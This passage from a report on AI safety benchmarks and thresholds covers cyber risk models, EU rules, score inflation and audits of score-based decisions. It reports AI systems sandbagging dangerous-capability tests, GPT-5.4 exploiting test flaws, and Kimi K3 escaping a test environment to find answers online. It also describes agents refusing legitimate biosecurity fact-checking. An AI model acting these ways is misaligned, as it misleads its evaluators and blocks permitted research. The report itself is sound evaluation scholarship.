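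A threshold of the form "can solve tasks that take people two hours" rests on the assumption that longer tasks are more dangerous, but the table also shows that these experts didn't always think so. Although the 123-minute task took the best human team almost three times as long as the 42-minute task, Group A's average was slightly lower for the longer task. One member explained that the longer task was more tedious than creative and that the shorter one was more relevant to malware.

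The individual estimates are also fragile. For the easiest task, one expert's estimate dropped from 75% to 30% after a five-minute discussion. By the third task, the averages came from three people in Group A and two in Group B. Some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues present the results as a trial of the method. They conclude that more challenges of the same type won't help, and recommend uplift studies and other tests closer to the real activity.

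### How far disagreement moves the answer

Multiplying the six steps gives the expected loss per year. In this invented example, ten groups each make 20 attempts, the chance of getting in is 20%, the chance of succeeding with the malware is 25%, the chance of then achieving their aims is 50%, and each successful attack costs $4 million:

10 × 20 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 × $4 million = $20 million

If a language model raises the malware step from 25% to 50% and changes nothing else, the expected loss doubles to $40 million. The loss would double whatever the other five numbers were, because they appear in both calculations and cancel out. A developer with only a benchmark and an estimate for one step can therefore calculate how many times larger the loss becomes, but not whether it is large.

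For a model that can solve all of Cybench, the pilot's range of 40% to 65% gives a loss of $32 million to $52 million. AI accounts for $12 million to $32 million of that loss.

The two groups' answers differ even more. If the hardest task a model can solve is the 42-minute one, Group A's average implies an added loss of $13.2 million, about six times the $2.1 million implied by Group B's. If a regulator required safeguards once the added loss exceeded $10 million, a model would reach that threshold at the 42-minute task using Group A's estimates, but not even at the 123-minute task using Group B's.

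This disagreement is over a single step, and because that step is a probability starting at 25%, it can at most quadruple. The number of attackers and the damage have no such limit. If two experts differed by a factor of 1.5 on each of the six steps, always in the same direction, their final answers would differ by a factor of about 11.

### The larger models of December 2025

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), estimated all the steps. The researchers built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They divided each attack into named stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and multiplied together the chances of success at each stage. They used Cybench and also BountyBench, which tests whether an AI system can find, exploit or repair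 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small business. That attack required 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons, so the researchers asked a language model to play five experts for the other eight. Where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

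In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss for seven of the nine attacks. The estimated loss fell for the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that other experts can dispute specific ones. This is an advantage over the fivefold threshold, which is unexplained, so people who think it is wrong have nothing specific to correct.

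Since then, the best reported score has risen sharply on Cybench but not on BountyBench. SaferAI's 2025 calculations assumed that the best models could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best Cybench score at about 93% by July 2026 and excludes the benchmark from its own proposal as saturated. It puts the best BountyBench result at no more than 5 of 47 tasks on a first attempt. Five tasks is also 12.5% of the original 40, so this may be an old result that nobody has updated, and it is weak evidence that the benchmark is hard for current models.

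SaferAI's experts discussed a hypothetical model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. Such a model now exists, and their range implies that it multiplies the expected loss from their scenario by 1.6 to 2.6 if criminals can get full access to it. Cybench can't measure how much further the danger has risen since, because a model can already solve nearly all of it.

### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's High level refers to what a model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. A company with strict thresholds may feel pressure to relax them to match its competitors, so the researchers want a shared minimum that outsiders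 can check.

One proposal bases the threshold on a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. No model from before 2026 had completed it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview has since done so in six of ten. The proposal would require extra safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. This threshold is easier to defend than a figure such as 5%, because completing the whole attack is a recognisable change in what a model can do.

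Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, which must be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. This safeguard doesn't work, because with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, puts it at about 0.25%. A model with a 2% chance of completing the attack on each attempt therefore has an 18% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The researchers do say that testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, along with the computing budget, because models complete more steps when they can run for longer.

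Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm in dollars, starting from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage. They calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. The estimate of global damage has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the permitted access between about 7.5% and 0.75%. The researchers call these numbers illustrative and don't base their proposed rule on them. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological risk.

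### Benchmarks in EU law

The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks but sets no threshold score for them. The Act requires more testing and oversight for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk of serious harm across society. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes two ways a model can enter this category. Either suitable technical methods establish that it has "high-impact capabilities", or the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission's criteria include benchmark results.

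The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is another norm-referenced standard, but the reference group is other AI models instead of human experts. The standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, so an existing model could fall below it without becoming less dangerous. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than a specified amount of computation. That threshold is a definite number, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

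The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. An accompanying Code of Practice describes how developers of models with systemic risk can assess and reduce that risk. The third draft, which Vanschoren used, names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. It treats benchmarks as one method among several, alongside red teaming and uplift studies with people. It also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results should hold outside the test, so a developer can't satisfy it just by reporting a score.

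For *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. Of these questions, 0.8% were relevant to cyberattacks, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 0.4% to loss of control. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

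Even those percentages overstate the coverage. Of the 3,396 questions in the weapons category, only 17 tested knowledge or reasoning about such weapons, and most of the others concerned lawlessness or a general tendency to cause harm. Manipulation, by contrast, had 88.2% coverage, mainly because Prandi and colleagues counted hallucination questions towards it and classed many ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination.

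The six benchmarks were general, such as MMLU and a test of social bias. The study left out VCT, WMDP and Cybench, which developers use to test for the risks it found uncovered. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also run specialised tests. Their figures are good evidence that a developer can't use general benchmarks alone to show compliance, but they don't show that nobody is testing for these dangers.

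Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger", which would classify models using both general capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks that test for particular harmful behaviour. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study in October 2025 as one of six intended to inform how officials apply the Act. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

To limit costs, Vanschoren would divide the testing into two tiers. Every general-purpose model would go through a cheap set of capability benchmarks and some tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a minimum, or are intended for high-risk fields like medicine, would also go through detailed tests for risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Other models would usually be exempt from the detailed tests.

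The two parts of the proposal don't fit together well. Vanschoren argues for safety benchmarks mainly because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. But the first tier would exempt many such models before anyone tested them for the specific danger. A small model with mediocre general scores but unusual knowledge of virology might never be given the biology tests, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field.

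The second trigger would also add little where safety scores follow general capability, as Ren and colleagues found for about half of the benchmarks they studied. If the safety benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, a good result may not last after someone removes the refusals.

The proposal doesn't set the minimum score. Vanschoren would leave that to a group of experts from several disciplines, but doesn't say how they should choose it. Vanschoren also suggests reviewing benchmarks and thresholds about every six months.

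## What happens once decisions depend on a benchmark

When a score helps decide which safeguards a model needs, its developer has a reason to care about the score itself, not only what it measures. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in American social programmes in the 1970s. He argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

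One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that school tests could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

### A school district that changed its test

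*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) measured the problem in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to a similar one. It published the results, and people in the district thought a lot depended on them. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

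The scores are in years of schooling. A score of 3.7 is average for a third grader in spring, and each 0.1 is about a month. These are the maths results for the median school:

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

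Official maths scores dropped when the test changed and then recovered completely, but on the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. This shows that the gains on the new test didn't carry over to a very similar one. It doesn't prove that the 1990 pupils knew less maths, because schools in 1986 may have been preparing pupils for the old test, which would have inflated those scores too.

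Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave 136 pupils a second version of the new test, also with nothing at stake. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile on both versions, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. The reading results are less clear, because reading scores on the new test hardly rose after the first year.

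*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, criticizes the study for never identifying the district or the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district had pulled out weeks before testing because of the political risk.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) used public data to compare Texas fourth graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On the state's own test, which affected teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay, scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the pupils' ethnic group. On a national test with no such consequences, they rose by 0.13 to 0.15. In maths, Texas pupils improved more than the national average on the national test and made still larger gains on the state test, so an inflated gain can be partly real.

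### How a score can change while the danger doesn't

An AI model's score can rise because its training data included the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example from 2023, when GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added to a programming contest site before 5 September 2021 but couldn't solve any added later. The review also cites a 2024 study of 30 models that found only nine came with any report of overlap between test and training data.

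Contamination of a test for dangerous capabilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because the questions it memorised were meant to represent many others that it may not be able to answer.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test without using any of its questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-Bench, a test of programming. Searching the training data for copied questions wouldn't reveal this kind of training.

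Koretz and colleagues looked for the equivalent in schools by writing new tests with the same content as a district's official test but different kinds of question, such as open-ended ones. Such questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers first measured how much harder in two other districts, one where little depended on test results and one that had high-stakes testing but used a different test. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the original district did much worse on the new questions, particularly in maths. Researchers could try the same with ProtocolQA by rewriting its questions in an unfamiliar format and checking whether some models' scores fall much more than others'.

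Developers can report results selectively without changing the model. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer can also choose among repeated runs of a single model. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Its average score is 50%, but over ten runs, its best score will typically be about 58% and its worst about 42%. The developer could put the higher score in an advertisement and the lower one in a safety report without falsifying either.

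Finally, testers can get a low score by making too little effort to elicit the model's abilities. The low score can also be deliberate, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing well on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hit a particular score. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may therefore understate what a model can do, even if the model does very well on other tests.

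High scores in programming and biology attract customers, but high scores on hacking and weapons tests can bring a developer restrictions and delays. The two kinds of test often involve similar tasks, such as finding bugs, a skill that can help both programmers and attackers. A company could spend weeks getting its model to do well on a benchmark it plans to advertise and only an afternoon on a similar test of dangerous capabilities, then report both results truthfully. Outsiders could look for this by comparing the company's marketing with its safety reports. If a model did well on laboratory problems in the marketing and poorly on similar problems in the safety reports, the company should have to explain why.

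### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A danger score can also fall because the model really has become less capable. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had caused such a fall in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it was about to publish. It had noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising during the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

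It then ran its own test of whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

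This is better evidence than most developers offer, because Moonshot compared two versions of the same model and changed the training data instead of only teaching the model to refuse. But the cuts may have lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may have only 21 tasks. If so, the rise from Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much less likely to be chance.

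More tasks and repeated runs would show whether the drop from 90.5% to 81% is real. A real drop should also appear on hacking tests that Moonshot didn't design, just as a real improvement in maths should have appeared on the district's old test. Outsiders would need both versions of the model for this comparison, and Moonshot has published only the version with the cuts. Both versions should score about the same on ordinary programming, since otherwise Moonshot might have made the model worse at everything.

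Testers should also allow more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need only four or five attempts to match what the other version did in three. An attacker would then need a little more time and money to get around the cuts. If the released model never solves some tasks, the cuts matter more, because extra attempts can't make up for them.

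The most demanding check is to train the released model on hacking material and see how quickly the ability returns. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same training. If a few hours of cheap training brought the score back to 90.5%, the model would have lost some ability, but the loss would offer little protection against a competent attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June, and that neither model completed the hardest one. On another network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos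 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

AISI's results show that plenty of ability remains after Moonshot's cuts, but they can't show how much Moonshot removed, because they don't include the version without the cuts. The results fit Moonshot's more modest claim that K3.1 Pro doesn't go beyond closed models that have been public for at least three months.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested the older Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a test of developing complete exploits from a known flaw. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would show whether the large rise Moonshot measured also appears on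 a test the company doesn't control.

### The people affected by a misleading score

The new Kimi model's score on Moonshot's hacking test was more than double the old model's, but a reader of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) could easily take the headline to mean that the new model is worse at hacking. The headline is accurate if it compares the new model with the version that Moonshot didn't release. A business that put off updating its software because of this misreading would be relying on false reassurance.

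Eriksson and colleagues describe a medical example of false reassurance. A program seemed to be good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays because it recognised chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital that trusted the original score would have been most misled about patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who needed the diagnosis most.

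Restrictions based on weak evidence also do harm when they interrupt work meant to help people understand the risk. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using a group of Claude agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. This worked well until the subject matter began to trigger refusals. Nearly every model Turner tried refused, and Turner finished the job by hand.

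This is one person's experience, and nothing links the refusals to a particular benchmark score. The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's 85% reduction in Claude Fable 5's biology blocks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks had stopped legitimate work.

Researchers know when a model refuses to help them, and they can complain or try another one. People who would be harmed by a missed danger usually don't know that anyone has missed it, so that harm won't appear in customer feedback. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, even if missed dangers are the greater risk. Developers need to look for both kinds of harm, whether or not these effects count as part of a test's validity.

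### Open questions and secret ones

If a benchmark's questions are public, anyone can look for mistakes in them and repeat the test. But developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model may look up the answers during the test. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

Keeping the questions secret makes all of this harder, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. For example, Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and OpenAI paid for it. The two kept their partnership secret until late 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and used the model's FrontierMath score as a selling point. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but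 outsiders had no way to check.

Deciding whether to publish a benchmark's questions is harder when it tests for dangerous capabilities, because detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. WMDP uses less direct questions so that they could be published. Moonshot's hacking test is private, and Moonshot has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

As a compromise, Texas published its questions after each exam and wrote new ones for the next year, with a few unpublished trial questions to keep the difficulty consistent. Parents and teachers could see what the state had asked, and pupils couldn't memorise next year's answers. But Klein and colleagues note that the new questions were very similar to the old ones in format and content, so schools could still prepare pupils for the kind of question they would get. Replacing an AI benchmark's questions every year would similarly prevent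 contamination, but not training aimed at the format.

Alternatively, an organisation independent of the developer could hold the questions, just as an outside evaluator did the checking in Texarkana. The organisation could publish a sample and let other researchers inspect the rest under supervision. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, it has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them for training.

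### The case against benchmarks, and a reply

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure and gaming. One study they cite found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers had been reused from other domains, so repurposing was common well before companies began testing for weapons knowledge. Another found that only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results.

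Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" provide the assurances that policymakers want, partly because the people involved want different things. Academics may be interested in new methods and companies in sales, while regulators need to know what will happen when people use a model. Eriksson and colleagues want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust, though they don't think everyone has to use the same benchmarks.

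The review is good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are. It started from one well-known critical paper, followed citations in both directions, and kept only publications whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. This excluded most papers that introduced or used benchmarks.

Benchmarks can still be worth having even if they can't provide assurance alone, since the usual alternative is for a company to rely on its own judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the industry can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements, whether from companies or outside evaluators. Cotra wants both to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors can learn from it and independent scientists can reach their own conclusions. Outsiders could then also tell which evaluators are good.

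Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, and doubts some benchmarks, saying it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the ones used to test alignment. But the argument also applies to shared tests. Because Anthropic had published both numbers, Ho and Berg could point out that a fivefold uplift from 25% made no sense on an ordinary percentage scale. They would have had nothing to correct if Anthropic had said only that its experts weren't worried. A published score also makes it harder for a company to change its mind quietly, because readers can ask why a result that counted as alarming last year no longer does.

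This discipline is weaker when companies choose their own tests, run them privately and decide afterwards which results matter. It also weakens as developers become familiar with a test. Koretz and colleagues could detect the inflated maths scores because they had a second test that the district had stopped preparing pupils for. AISI's simulated networks were new when K3.1 Pro attacked them, which is one reason to give that result more weight than Moonshot's own. If developers start training models for those networks, AISI will need different ones.

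## How to audit the step from score to decision

An outsider usually can't repeat a developer's tests, but can check whether the published results justify the decision the developer based on them. This means judging the argument separately from its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

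### A procedure for outside reviewers

The procedure below uses Kane's chain of inferences and adds an order of work.

1. Write down the decision and the exact claim behind it. The decision should include the alternative, such as releasing a model with biology filters instead of without them. The claim should name the model version, the score, the comparison group and the threat.
2. Lay out every inference between the model's answers and the decision.
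3. For each inference, name the assumption it needs and a finding that would defeat it. If no finding could count against an assumption, it is too vague to check.
4. Grade the evidence for each assumption.
5. Test the weakest link first.
6. Check what the decision does in practice, including any harm to people it wasn't aimed at.
7. Set a date or an event that reopens the audit.

For most purposes, four grades are enough to describe the evidence for each assumption. The grade is "direct" if researchers have checked the assumption on this model, and "indirect" if they checked it on an older model or a similar task. It is "assumed" if nobody has checked the assumption, however sensible it sounds, and "contradicted" if the available evidence goes against it.

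Starting with the weakest link saves time, because one broken link is enough to defeat the argument. For example, an auditor might give the first three links in an argument a 95%, 95% and 90% chance of holding, but the last only a 30% chance even if the others hold. The chance that all four hold is then 24%. Proving the first three would raise it only to 30%, while raising the last link to 60% would raise it to 49%. People may still work on the strong links first, because adding questions to a benchmark is much easier than running a laboratory trial.

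Audits also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A new model, a better elicitation method, a change in safeguards or the publication of a model's weights should each trigger this. The conditions in Schmon's proposed Validity Transfer Report could serve as a starting list. A change of policy can also be enough. Anthropic brought three new versions of its safety policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so an audit of whether a model met the policy might have needed rechecking twice in ten weeks, even if the model had stayed the same.

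### Fitting the claim to the measurement

Many errors are easy to find once the auditor has written the claim down precisely. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions that biologists learn to ask about one another's papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? In one example, researchers find that treated cells contain less of a protein and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. Their measurement may be good, but the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Batalis makes a similar point about tests like ProtocolQA. A model's ability to find errors added to a published protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

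Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a way to work out what further evidence a claim needs. They ask whether the claim is about something researchers can observe or about an abstract ability, and whether it is the same thing the benchmark measured. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Their framework gives roughly these results for ProtocolQA:

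| Claim about the model | How it relates to the test | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| It finds planted errors in protocols like these | The same thing | Good coverage of protocols, and similar results under other conditions |
| It helps people fix failed experiments | A different outcome that researchers can observe | A comparison of scores with that outcome |
| It is good at biological troubleshooting | An ability that nobody can observe directly | Close agreement with other troubleshooting tests, and less with tests of other abilities |

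The framework suits borrowed benchmarks because an auditor can start from an existing score and look for claims it supports. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. A high GPQA score might justify saying that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science, even if it is poor evidence of general reasoning ability. They object to discarding a measurement just because it can't support the most ambitious claim made from it. However, they describe their ratings of the evidence as subjective, so two auditors using the framework could disagree.

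The claim also determines how the tester should run the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best from claims about how models compare. A fair comparison gives each model the same tools and budget, but a model may be capable of more than it shows under those conditions. The UK AI Security Institute improved models' performance on simulated computer networks by up to 59% by raising their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test didn't establish the best the models could do.

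Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators check every time for refusals, contamination, broken questions, deliberate underperformance and shortcuts like these, and report how each affected the score.

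Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting what Anthropic calls "safety evaluations". These test propensity, meaning how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm when it responds to a request. For example, a tester might ask about the right dose of a drug and check whether the model handles the question safely. ProtocolQA and VCT test capability instead.

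An auditor may need evidence of both a model's capabilities and its behaviour, but shouldn't substitute one for the other. A model that refuses to explain how to evade DNA screening may still know how to do it, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends keeping capability results, behaviour and companies' disclosures separate instead of combining them into one safety score. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should test models before adding safeguards, to learn what the safeguards have to stop, and again afterwards, to check whether they stop it.

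### The model scored below experts on ProtocolQA

One argument to audit is that a model scored below experts on ProtocolQA, so its developer may release it without biological safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's results are a convenient test case, although OpenAI treated the model as High and didn't make this argument. Astra scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as successes, and the threshold was 54%.

The claim needs correcting before the audit can start. OpenAI's threshold was the 80th percentile of 19 scientists, so Astra scored below a strong member of the group, but may not have scored below the average one. With that change, the chain looks like this:

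| Inference | Assumption | What would defeat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From answers to score | Refusals and marking don't hide much ability | A score above 54% after fairer marking | Direct, for refusals |
| From this score to similar questions | The 108 questions represent others like them | A score above 54% on a new set | Indirect, with a margin of about nine points |
| From similar questions to real troubleshooting | A model that misses planted errors is also bad at diagnosing real failures | Good results on another troubleshooting test | Contradicted |
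| From troubleshooting to danger | A model below the threshold can't give a novice meaningful help | Useful help from a weaker troubleshooter, or help with other steps | Assumed |
| From danger to release | Any remaining risk is small enough to do without safeguards | A likely harm greater than the cost of the safeguards | Assumed |

The first two inferences mostly hold. Astra probably finds fewer planted errors than a scientist at the threshold, but the wide margin of error leaves some doubt.

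The third inference fails on evidence from the same system card. Astra scored 56% on VCT, which also tests troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged 22%. One of the two tests may be misleading. VCT gives the model a list of statements to judge, which could make it easier for a model than diagnosing a problem unaided. But a developer can't rule out danger from the low score alone without explaining the high one.

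The fourth inference would still be a problem if VCT didn't exist, because a model needn't match a top scientist to help a novice. The threshold would need to be the level below which a model's help isn't useful, and nobody knows where that is. The model might also help with tasks other than troubleshooting, such as planning.

The score doesn't justify releasing the model without safeguards. It supports only the narrow claim about planted errors, under the conditions OpenAI used.

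A developer could repair the third inference with fairly little effort. It could present failed experiments as a confused beginner would describe them, let the beginner ask follow-up questions, and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the model's advice was still poor after serious elicitation, the low ProtocolQA score would be more convincing. The developer would also have to find out why the model did so well on VCT.

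Repairing the fourth inference requires a trial with people, and the trial must be large for its result to be reassuring. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the people with only the internet managed to grow human cells. Suppose a developer repeats that task with a new model, and the model makes no difference. The developer would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes an improvement of 20 percentage points. Excluding an improvement of ten points with the same probability would require about 390 in each group, or roughly five times as many participants in total as Active Site had. The trial would also cover only one of the tasks an attacker has to complete.

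### The model beat expert virologists on VCT

Somebody who quoted only Astra's VCT score could argue for nearly the opposite decision: the model beat expert virologists, so access must be restricted.

The inferences closest to the test are strong here. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 34 percentage points above the experts, and with 322 questions, the margin of error on its score is only about five points. Shortcuts in the questions could explain the result, but Astra's similar score on VCT-v2 makes that less likely. An auditor can therefore accept that Astra is better than specialists at picking out true statements about virology problems.

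It's less certain that Astra can give equally good advice without a list of statements to choose from. As Batalis illustrates, many people who can't name the capital of Laos would recognise Vientiane in a list. The evidence is indirect, but a developer could improve it at little cost by removing the options and asking virologists to grade the model's written answers.

The weakest inference is that good advice brings a person much closer to making a weapon, and its grade for Astra is "assumed". Active Site's trial was too small, and its models too old, to show that Astra is harmless, but it shows that a developer can't infer large uplift from a high VCT score alone.

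The decision is also too vague. "Restricted" could mean blocking a few virology topics, checking the identity of some users or withholding the model from everyone. Each option would need evidence that a VCT score can't provide: that it stops attackers, who may be able to switch to another model, and that it doesn't block too much legitimate research.

So the score doesn't establish that access must be restricted, but it does show that VCT no longer gives any reassurance about this model. If an attack would be bad enough, losing that reassurance can justify more demanding tests and targeted filters that the developer can later loosen. OpenAI's precautionary treatment of Astra is easier to defend than either of the two arguments.

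To repair the argument, researchers could give one group Astra, give another an older model with a lower VCT score, and limit a third to the internet. They should include people with some laboratory training as well as novices. If Astra's users did much better, the developer would need to test the proposed restriction. It could measure how often skilled testers get past the filters, and ask biologists to submit ordinary requests to see how many the filters block.

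### How much evidence each use needs

How much evidence a score needs depends on how people use it. Tracking trends needs the least. The benchmark has to distinguish between the models of interest, and testers have to run it the same way each time, but no one has to make a claim about weapons. Trends can still mislead if the testing method changes. When Anthropic changed how it ran VCT, two of its models switched order in the ranking.

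When a developer uses benchmark scores to choose which models get more intensive tests, the main risk is that a dangerous model scores low and never gets them. The developer therefore needs evidence that this seldom happens. A false alarm matters less because it only leads to some extra testing.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how regulators could apply the EU's legal principle of proportionality to AI testing. Several of them work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test that a regulator wants a developer to run is suitable if it provides useful information about the risk, and necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly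 outweigh its benefit, given how risky the model seems and how much the developer can afford.

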